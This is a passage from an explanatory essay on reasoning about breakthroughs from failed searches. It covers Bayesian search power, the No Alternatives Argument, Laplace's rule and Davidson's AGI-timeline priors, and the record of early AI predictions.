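- The goal is unreachable, so the search was bound to fail. This has probability 1 − p.

The probability that the goal is reachable, given the failure, is the first way's share of the total:

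p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

After a failed search, we multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the failure, 1 − s, where s is the search's power, or the chance that it would have succeeded if there were something to find. If we start at 50%, a failed search with a power of 90% brings us down to about 9%, while one with a power of 5% leaves us at about 49%. A search that could not have succeeded has a power of zero, so its failure should change nothing.

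Two invented cases show how this works over time. In both, we start at 50% and researchers then fail for 50 years. If the goal is reachable, the wait for success is exponentially distributed, so the chance of success is the same each year, however long people have already tried. The power after t years is then 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the mean wait and the only difference between the cases.

| | Mean wait of 50 years | Mean wait of 500 years |
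|---|---|---|
| Power of the 50-year search | 63% | 10% |
| Probability that the goal is reachable, after the failure | 27% | 47.5% |
| Chance of success in the next ten years, before the search began | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Chance of success in the next ten years, after the failure | 4.9% | 0.9% |

The failure lowers the probability that the goal is reachable far more in the first case, because a reachable goal would probably have been reached by now. Yet an investor who wants a result within ten years should still prefer the first goal, which has about a 5% chance of success in that time, compared with about 1% for the second. The second goal is more likely to be reachable, but reaching it would probably take centuries. People who argue about whether a goal is "realistic" often confuse the probability that it can be reached at all with the probability that it will be reached soon, though the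 same record of failure can leave one high and the other low.

Usually nobody knows the mean wait either. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the goal is unreachable, a 25% chance that the mean wait is 50 years, and a 25% chance that it is 500 years. After 50 years of failure, these probabilities become about 61%, 11% and 28%. The failure makes a fairly short mean wait less likely, but it raises both the chance that the goal is unreachable and the chance that it is reachable but very hard.

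An unsuccessful search can also make it less likely that the object is there at all, but more likely that the next place searched will contain it. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%. But the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left.

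An inventor who starts out certain that a machine is possible can't learn from failure that it is impossible. Sherlock Holmes is in the same position in a story that Falk and colleagues discuss, where he is sure that one of six busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. No number of broken busts can lower a prior of 100%, so each failure makes him more hopeful about the next bust.

Engineers who test a fixed list of candidate materials are doing something like searching a desk drawer by drawer, and they may reasonably feel that they are getting closer. People looking for an undiscovered idea rarely have such a list. With an exponential wait, the chance of success in the next ten years falls with every year of failure, as it does in both of the invented cases.

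### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

According to a popular slogan, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this slogan using the law of likelihood. Under this law, the likelihood ratio shows which of two hypotheses an observation favours, and how strongly.

One of his examples is about whether two living species share an ancestor. If they do, and evolution is gradual, intermediate forms must once have lived, so finding a fossil of one would favour common ancestry. But if finding such a fossil is more probable under common ancestry, failing to find one must be more probable under separate ancestry. The failure is therefore evidence against a common ancestor, and the slogan, taken literally, is false.

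But it is often nearly true. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that biologists have a 1% chance of finding the fossil if the species share an ancestor and a 0.1% chance of finding something that looks like it if they don't. A find would favour common ancestry by a factor of 10, while failing to find one would favour separate ancestry by a factor of only 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. Sober thinks ignoring such a small effect does little harm.

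A failed search can be strong evidence that there is nothing to find. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They expected the bands of light in their instrument to shift by 0.4 of a band's width, but they measured less than a twentieth of that. The instrument could easily have registered the expected shift, so its absence was strong evidence against the ether theory they were testing. Louis Pasteur's failure to find the microbe that causes rabies under his microscope was much weaker evidence. He suspected, correctly, that the microbe was too small to see, so even a careful search was almost certain to miss it.

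Even Dugald Bell, the geologist who was credited with the slogan in the 1890s, didn't always follow it. Some of his colleagues believed that floating ice had dropped Britain's stray boulders when the sea covered the land. Bell objected that the sea would have left traces in many places, and that hardly any had been found.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer (2024) considers the view that such absences matter when evidence is highly expected. Brewer calls this the Probabilistic View and finds it incomplete. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's crustal plates began to move. Some infer a late start because the oldest rocks lack blueschist, which forms where one plate slides beneath another. Others reply that early blueschist may have eroded away, or that the hotter early Earth may not have formed any. Brewer defends the first group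 on pragmatic grounds, because treating the absence as evidence leads geologists to investigate whether the rock would have survived. That is a good reason to do the research, but not to lower the probability of an early start before anyone has done it. The geologists are, in effect, trying to find the value of s.

### When a failed search supports a theory

A failed search can also support a claim, if people were searching for alternatives to it. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass, partly because nobody could find another explanation that fitted the data. They had no direct evidence for it until 2012, when experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson.

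Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when this kind of reasoning is valid. The difficulty is that a theory about particles makes no prediction about how many rival theories physicists will think of. They connect the two through the number of rivals that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Their argument uses four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
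- F is the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and have not found one. An alternative has to meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the same data and make distinguishable predictions about the same future experiments.
- Y is the number of such alternatives that exist. A theory that differs only in the value of a parameter doesn't count as a separate one.
- D is the difficulty of finding an alternative, which includes the limits of the scientists' ability and resources.

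They then make five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one doesn't change the probability of T.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists will fail to find one, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
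5. We are unsure how many alternatives there are. For at least two of the numbers we consider possible, the larger one makes both F and T less likely.

From these they prove that F raises the probability of T. The proof comes down to one expression:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

yᵢ is the probability that there are i alternatives, and dⱼ is the probability that the difficulty is j. tᵢ is the chance that the theory is adequate given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ is the chance that scientists find none of those i alternatives at difficulty j. The sum runs over every pair of numbers i and k and every level of difficulty. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if i is larger, neither can be positive. The product of the brackets is therefore never negative, and by the fifth assumption at least one term in the sum is positive.

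Suppose that our theory has either no alternatives or four, with equal probability. If there are none, the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, and scientists are certain to find no alternative. If there are four, the theory has a 20% chance of being adequate, and scientists have a 40% chance of missing all four. Before the search, the theory has a 55% chance of being adequate. After a failed search, the probability that there are no alternatives rises from 50% to 71%, and the probability that the theory is adequate rises to 70%.

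A sceptic may object that there could be infinitely many alternatives. Dawid and colleagues show that the result still holds unless the sceptic is completely certain that there are infinitely many.

### Too hard, or too few people looking?

Dawid and colleagues raise the most damaging objection to their own argument. Scientists may have found no alternative because there is none, or because the problem is too hard for them. Their failure supports both explanations, and it may support the second more.

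To see this, suppose we don't know how hard the problem in the example is. There is a 50% chance that it is as hard as before, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that scientists would miss all four alternatives 95% of the time. The failed search now raises the probability of the theory only from 55% to 62%, and it raises the probability that the problem is the harder kind from 50% to 58%. If we were sure that the problem was the harder kind, the probability of the theory would rise by just one percentage point.

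Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem guarantees only that the probability goes up, possibly by a negligible amount, which would be no reason to trust an untested theory. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the rise is significant if we start with assumptions that are plausible in a successful research field. That seems a fair answer, but it means that much of the support comes from the field's past successes and not from the failed search.

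Dawid's wider programme uses those successes. If theories from one research tradition keep making correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, because otherwise the scientists would have been very lucky to pick the right ones. A new theory from the same tradition may then have few alternatives too. Another of his arguments gives a theory credit for explaining things that nobody designed it to explain. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) cites his position that scientists need at least two of the three arguments together, and says the obvious weak point of an argument from failed search alone is that there may be alternatives nobody has thought of. More data of the usual kind can't remove this weakness because, as *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) points out, the data that support a theory would support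 any unconceived alternative equally well.

Other critics have questioned the assumptions. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects to the fourth and fifth, which make a theory less likely when it has more rivals. He argues that this is plausible only if we treat theories like lottery tickets, or if we already accept that facts about scientists can be evidence about nature, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. He is right that a strict empiricist need not be persuaded. His numerical counterexample is less convincing, because he removes one hypothesis from ten and lets the removal lower the probability of some of the others twice. The second assumption also looks doubtful, since a problem with very few solutions may well be a hard one. However, Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem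 that doesn't need it.

A field may also have found no alternatives because few people looked for them. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that no field ever has just one theory, and gives quantum gravity as an example. A scientific community can exclude rivals by requiring any "proper" theory to keep the features that its favourite happens to have. The community's agreement may also have sociological causes. If most physicists work on one theory, few are left to look for another, and the absence of alternatives then reflects what physicists chose to work on more than the merits of the theory. The paper's proposed remedy is for scientists to develop more rival theories, which would also make any later failed search stronger evidence that there is nothing to find.

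People sometimes reason the same way about technology, arguing that because nobody has found another way to build a machine, the current way must work. This argument is weaker than the one about theories. Some description of particles has to fit the observations, so when rival theories fail, the theory we have becomes more probable. But there need not be any method that leads to an automated AI researcher. If nobody can find an alternative to scaling up deep learning, that may be because no method will work, including that one.

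### When nobody has found a good reason

A sceptic may disbelieve in a breakthrough because nobody has given a good reason to believe in it. Eva and Hartmann (2017) show in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that this reasoning can be valid. They adapt the no alternatives argument by considering how many good arguments for a hypothesis exist, found or unfound. The more such arguments exist, the more likely the hypothesis is to be true and the less likely we are to have found none. If we have found none, there are probably few, so the hypothesis becomes less likely.

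If the lack of good reasons to expect a breakthrough counts against it, an enthusiast can reply that the lack of good reasons to think it impossible counts in its favor. Eva and Hartmann accept this objection as a strong restriction on the reasoning. Counting only one of these absences ignores half of the evidence. They allow an exception for cases where there could be no independent arguments on the other side, as with green goblins, which we reject simply because we have no reason to believe in them. Menon denies that the reasoning is analogous to the no alternatives argument at all.

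The failure to show that a machine is possible and the failure to prove it impossible need not cancel out, because one search may have been much better than the other. Suppose that if the machine were possible, people would have had a 60% chance of showing this by now, and that if it were impossible, they would have had a 10% chance of proving it. Since both searches have failed, the odds that the machine is possible should be multiplied by 0.4 / 0.9, which lowers a 50% estimate to 31%. For most technologies, people have made little effort to prove impossibility, so the lack of a proof is weak evidence that the technology is possible.

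### What to ask about a failed search

Anyone who cites decades of failure should be able to say how many people were looking. If the number of researchers doubles every ten years, more than half of the work in a 50-year search is done in the last ten. In other fields the effort shrinks. Few people tried to train layered neural networks in the decade after Minsky and Papert judged them unpromising, so the lack of success in those years mostly reflects how little anyone tried.

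The length of a failed search means little until we compare it with how long success should have taken. Fifty years of failure tells us much more about a problem that should take five years than about one that should take five hundred. When nobody has a good estimate of that time, we can use Laplace's rule or Tom Davidson's model to get a rough chance of success from the number of failed trials.

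Tools can matter more than either. The first LIGO detectors found no gravitational waves between 2002 and 2010. Physicists had estimated that detectors of that generation would probably pick up a merger of two neutron stars about once in 50 years, so even ten years of continuous observation would have had only about an 18% chance of detecting one. In September 2015, much more sensitive detectors picked up waves from two merging black holes almost as soon as they were running.

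Early AI researchers had a similar handicap. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of 1985, would have needed around five million years to do them. The failure of researchers in the 1980s to build such a model is therefore not evidence about whether the method works. Critics of AI were right, however, to count it against the methods that those researchers had enough computing power to try.

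Finally, how much a failed search shows depends on how much of the space the searchers covered. In 1989 Clement Lam and colleagues reported that a computer had gone through every possible case without finding a projective plane of order 10, a highly regular arrangement of points and lines. Barring a computing error, their search had a power of 100%, so its failure settled the question. Mathematicians have also shown that no odd number below 10¹⁵⁰⁰ is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is, but this leaves infinitely many larger odd numbers to rule out.

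Nobody can list all the possible designs for a thinking machine or a fusion reactor, so people have to judge what share of them has been tried. It helps to ask how different the attempts were. If a hundred laboratories try small variations on one design and all fail for the same reason, they have learned a lot about that design but very little about the others.

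## What are the odds of a breakthrough in a given period?

It may seem absurd to put odds on a breakthrough that needs an idea nobody has had yet. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can work out today what people will first learn tomorrow, because anyone who did would already know it today. Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

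The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with an imagined Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, and the first describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. The prediction can no longer come true, because the speaker has just invented the wheel by describing it.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but a forecaster usually wants to know only whether people will make one. The wheel is unusual because describing it amounts to designing it. "People will fly" describes what a machine will do without explaining how, as does the definition of AGI. A forecaster can estimate how often people solve problems of a certain kind without knowing the solutions, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper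 accepted that some predictions about society are possible. His argument is strongest for discoveries that nobody can describe in advance. For example, nobody in 1890 could have given odds on the discovery of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen made five years later.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for events that have never happened, such as the arrival of AGI.

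Suppose that each year of research has the same chance of success, p, but we don't know what it is. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failed years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of n failures followed by m more is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years will fail, given that n already have, which is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of success within the next m years is therefore

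m / (n + 1 + m)

Historians usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI. The rule puts the chance that they build it in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036, at 16/81, or about 20%.

For 1956, with no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. These odds are too high, because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. The rule also gives the first trial a 50% chance however long it is, so counting months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first ten years from 91% to 99%.

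This early optimism also inflates later estimates, because under the rule only the record of failure lowers the odds. For a building that has stood for 30 days, the rule gives even odds that it will be gone within another 31, even though most buildings stand for decades.

### A lower starting point

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first unit of effort. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AGI might arrive.

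Laplace's rule works as if we had seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the research began. Davidson calls these "virtual" observations. If we keep one virtual success but assume X − 1 virtual failures, the first-trial probability becomes 1/X. After n real failures, the next year has a 1 / (X + n) chance of success. To find the chance that the next m years all fail, we multiply their separate chances of failure:

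(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … = (X − 1 + n) / (X − 1 + n + m)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success within the next m years is then

m / (X − 1 + n + m)

For AGI by the end of 2036, n is 64 and m is 16. Setting X to 2 gives the same 20% as Laplace's rule, while setting X to 300 gives 16/379, or about 4%. The table shows how much 64 years of failure change the estimate for different starting points.

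| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Failure greatly lowers the estimate of someone who started out optimistic, but barely changes the estimate of someone who expected AGI to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the record since 1956 can't justify a very low estimate. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must be relying mostly on a belief they could have held in 1956, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. But the record also limits how high the estimate can go. In this version of the model, it can't exceed 20% for 2021–2036, whatever the first-trial probability.

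### Davidson's four inputs

A forecaster who uses the model has to choose four things:

- The first-trial probability affects the result most. With one virtual success, there is an even chance of success within the first X − 1 trials. Choosing 1/300 therefore means giving even odds in 1956 that AGI would take no more than 299 years.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If we start at 1/100 a year, 50 failed years reduce this to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one and 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the first of these changes far too large and the last far too small, so he preferred a number between 0.5 and 1.
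- The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Since technology changed slowly in ancient times, he gave those years less weight. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 trials.
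- A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, or a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system.

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at groups of comparable cases. He put most trust in the group of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. That suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/76, but the list leaves out technologies that failed. His estimates from this group range from an optimistic 1/50 to a conservative 1/300.

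He used other groups to set upper limits. If two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI might, such events are rare enough to suggest a first-trial probability below 1/130. In 2020, researchers were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies. If each had much more than a 1/100 chance per year, we should expect an implausible number of them within a decade. Mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least relevant group, suggested about 1/170.

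Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as his central estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of his report, mistakenly gives his best guess for this probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would put the chance by 2036 at about 15%.

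### From 4% to 8%

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was about 4% when he counted calendar years as trials, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. The last two figures are higher because AI research was growing unusually fast. He assumed that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with a historical average of 4.3% for American research overall, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. The computation used to develop the largest systems was growing even faster.

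He gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights because nobody had built AGI by 2020. This gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious and more aggressive choices gave a range of 1% to 18% by 2036.

If a breakthrough might be impossible, assuming a higher chance of early success can lead to a lower forecast after years of failure. Suppose we begin with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Under Laplace's rule, which sets the chance of success on the first trial at 1/2, 64 years of failure raise the chance of impossibility to over 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. With a first-trial chance of 1/100, the chance of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

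### What was the first trial?

It isn't clear what a "first trial" at AGI would have been. The researchers at Dartmouth were not making a one-year attempt that might have produced AGI by 1957. A constant chance per trial also poorly describes the history of the electric light bulb. Inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making one. Later inventors had some chance after Humphry Davy made wires glow with electricity in the early nineteenth century, and by the 1870s success was probably close to inevitable. A constant chance does suit Thomas Edison's search for a filament, in which he tried one material after another, but by then most of the work on electric light was done.

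Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic, and he tested how much this matters. In one variant of the model, researchers must complete several steps in order, so the annual chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. He set the variant and the original to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years. After the first 50 years, their annual chances differed by no more than a factor of about two. This result holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

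That answers the complaint about constant chances well, but it doesn't tell us what the first trial was. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing X from the median wait instead, by asking how many years one should have allowed in 1956 for an even chance of success. This question at least makes sense, though answering it requires ignoring everything that has happened since.

It is hard to set a first-trial probability without being influenced by what happened later, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out in a discussion of Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). We know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because researchers have failed to build it for 65 years. If we lower the first-trial probability for that reason and then also count the failures, we use the same evidence twice. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop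 expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer. Davidson replied that a machine able to automate nearly all labour would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range for the first-trial probability too low.

### How views have moved since 2021

Davidson deliberately ignored how AI systems work and how good they have become, so the years since 2021 affect his model only by adding another failure for each year without AGI. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with X = 300 gives a 10/379 (2.6%) chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2% in 2020.

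Forecasters who follow the technology have reacted very differently. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Robert Wiblin recalls that expected dates for AGI were getting later during 2025, then abruptly moved earlier after programmers found that new coding agents could complete substantial projects. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that in three months Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

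Wiblin warns that moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of technical progress. Davidson's estimate is useful as a fixed baseline for measuring those swings. Whether 8% or 2.6%, it leaves out most of what people have learned about AI since 1956, so it should not be treated as a current forecast.

### How long do mathematical conjectures stay open?

Mathematics offers better data than technology because mathematicians usually record when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports a study by AI Impacts, a research group interested in when advanced AI might arrive. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, along with these dates, and it updated the list in 2020.

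Many of the conjectures were still open, so averaging the solution times would have left out the hardest ones. The group used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study. Suppose 50 conjectures stayed open for at least 20 years and mathematicians solved one of them at age 20. The estimator then multiplies the estimated share still open by 49/50. Repeating this for every age at which mathematicians solved a conjecture produces a curve of the estimated share still open at each age. An open conjecture that is ten years old counts up to age ten and then drops out of the calculation.

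The share of conjectures still open closely matched an exponential decline, with half settled within 117 years and three quarters within 234. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year and about a 6% chance in any given decade.

On an exponential curve, a conjecture's chance of being solved in a given period doesn't fall as the conjecture gets older, whereas in Davidson's model it does. We might expect the chance to fall, since mathematicians should solve the easy conjectures early and leave the hard ones. Perhaps growth in the number of mathematicians has roughly cancelled out this effect.

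Bergal lists several biases that could affect the half-life estimate of 117 years. The estimate could be too short if people are more likely to remember old conjectures that were eventually solved, or too long if conjectures become famous because they are hard. There are also few cases behind the longest waits. Nobody knows which bias is largest, so the true half-life could be shorter or longer than estimated.

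Mathematicians can settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it, so there is nearly always something to find, but engineers looking for a new kind of machine may be looking for something that can't exist.

### When a rate per year stops working

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year. At the rate Bergal found, only about ten of a thousand open problems would be solved in those 20 months. But famous conjectures are a poor comparison for this list because it includes many obscure problems that few people had tried. Some of the 111 changes also recorded solutions found years earlier.

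Then the tools changed. In early January 2026 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. (They had announced a similar success on Christmas Day, but Erdős had settled that problem himself in 1977.) The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using AI to go through 700 problems marked as open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team said its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems without human help, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

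On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Most mathematicians had believed it, and the counterexample used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three other Erdős problems.

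A forecaster who applied Bergal's rate to the unit distance conjecture in May 2025 would have given it a 0.6% chance of being settled within a year. One surprise doesn't prove that estimate wrong, since events with a 0.6% chance sometimes happen. But it would have been a mistake to assume that researchers would get only as much done in a year in 2026 as they did in 1986. If new tools let them do 20 ordinary years of work in one, the chance for that year rises from 0.6% to about 11%.

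Counting attempts instead of years helps only while the attempts stay similar. DeepMind's agent solved about 2.5% of the problems it tried, but that rate applies to one agent and one set of problems, all of which people had already written in formal logic. A better agent should solve more of that set, and the same agent would probably solve a smaller share of the problems it had left unsolved. Language models are also unusually good at the areas of mathematics that Erdős liked, so their success rate there may not carry over to other areas.

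The new tools also changed how much effort people put in. Quanta Magazine reports that Noga Alon, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, stopped working on them once AI began to succeed, while amateurs with little training took them up. A forecaster who wants a rate per year therefore has to predict how much effort people will make and what tools they will use, as Davidson did when he counted researchers' work and computation.

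### Steps and routes

Estimates of this kind treat the goal as a single event. Forecasters who know something about how people might reach it can break the problem into parts, but the answer depends on how the parts combine. If three independent steps must all succeed and each has a 50% chance, the total chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If only one of five independent routes has to succeed and each has a 10% chance, the total chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

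The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that pessimists often mistake one possible route for a list of necessary steps. One example is cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. A critic might give a 10% chance to each of four steps: dying in a hospital, being frozen within hours, the storage company staying solvent, and doctors someday regrowing the body. Multiplied together, these give one chance in 10,000. But none of the steps is strictly necessary. People can die elsewhere, patients can stay frozen if the company goes bankrupt, and there may be ways to revive someone without regrowing a body. A sound objection would be evidence that the brain loses the essential information soon after death, because that would defeat every version of the plan.

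The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several routes at once, trying different ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium. In 1944 its engineers found that their original design for a plutonium bomb would not work, so they switched to another. A critic who had correctly predicted that the first design would fail, and concluded that the bomb would too, would have been wrong. The project is a favorable example, however, because we already know that it succeeded and it had an enormous budget. Most research groups can't afford to pursue every route at once.

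A plan whose steps are all necessary is also more likely to succeed if there are alternative methods for its steps. Suppose a plan has three such steps, and each can be done in two independent ways that each have a 50% chance of working. Each step then has a 75% chance of success, and the plan's chance rises from 12.5% with one method per step to 42%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps is right when every step is necessary. This applies to the four conditions in a dated claim about a breakthrough, because the claim is false if any one fails. AGI may also require several distinct abilities. Davidson calculated that if it needs three independent abilities, and researchers still lacked all three in 2020, the 20% chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule falls to 0.8%.

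These calculations are right only if the steps and routes are independent. If a single discovery would complete all three of the 50% steps, their combined chance is 50%, not 12.5%. Dependence between routes lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one unknown obstacle blocks all five routes, and that otherwise each independently has a 20% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 41% to 34%. If all five depend on the same undiscovered idea and nothing else, that chance is only 10%.

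## What does a record of broken promises show?

The odds worked out so far don't account for what researchers say about their own progress. Most people first hear of a possible breakthrough from somebody working on it, who says it is close. Sceptics usually reply that people in the field have said so before. AI and fusion power have the best-known records of missed dates, but the original documents show a more mixed history than the jokes about them suggest.

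### What the founders of AI promised

In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions about AI to their original sources. He concluded that the excitement was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, although people often exaggerate it. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

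Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so the wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24.

Some famous examples are less clear. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This defence is only partly convincing, because Simon did say that the machines would have the technical ability. He was describing comparative advantage, under which people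 keep some jobs even if machines can do all of them.

The most extreme promise may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months, when Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor, and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that AI would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981. Since both the quotation and Minsky's recollection are in doubt, it seems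 best to leave the quotation out of the record.

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The most optimistic group was wrong by 1992 and the middle group, on most definitions, by 2022. Nothing has yet contradicted the largest group. Armstrong and colleagues cite the survey as a single piece of evidence that experts who publish predictions may think differently from the rest of their field.

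AI researchers have not been promising human-level machines continuously since the 1950s. After about 1973, few experts discussed them as a medium-term possibility, and the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three published between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. For example, one helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that inflated hopes could end in disaster again.

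The early optimists did not convince everyone who heard them. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky argued that progress would be faster than John Pierce expected. Pierce was a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers. "These are nice bets," he replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly with optimists, he might have shared their excitement. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Pierce and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer. He admits that this is hard to know with hindsight.

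### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

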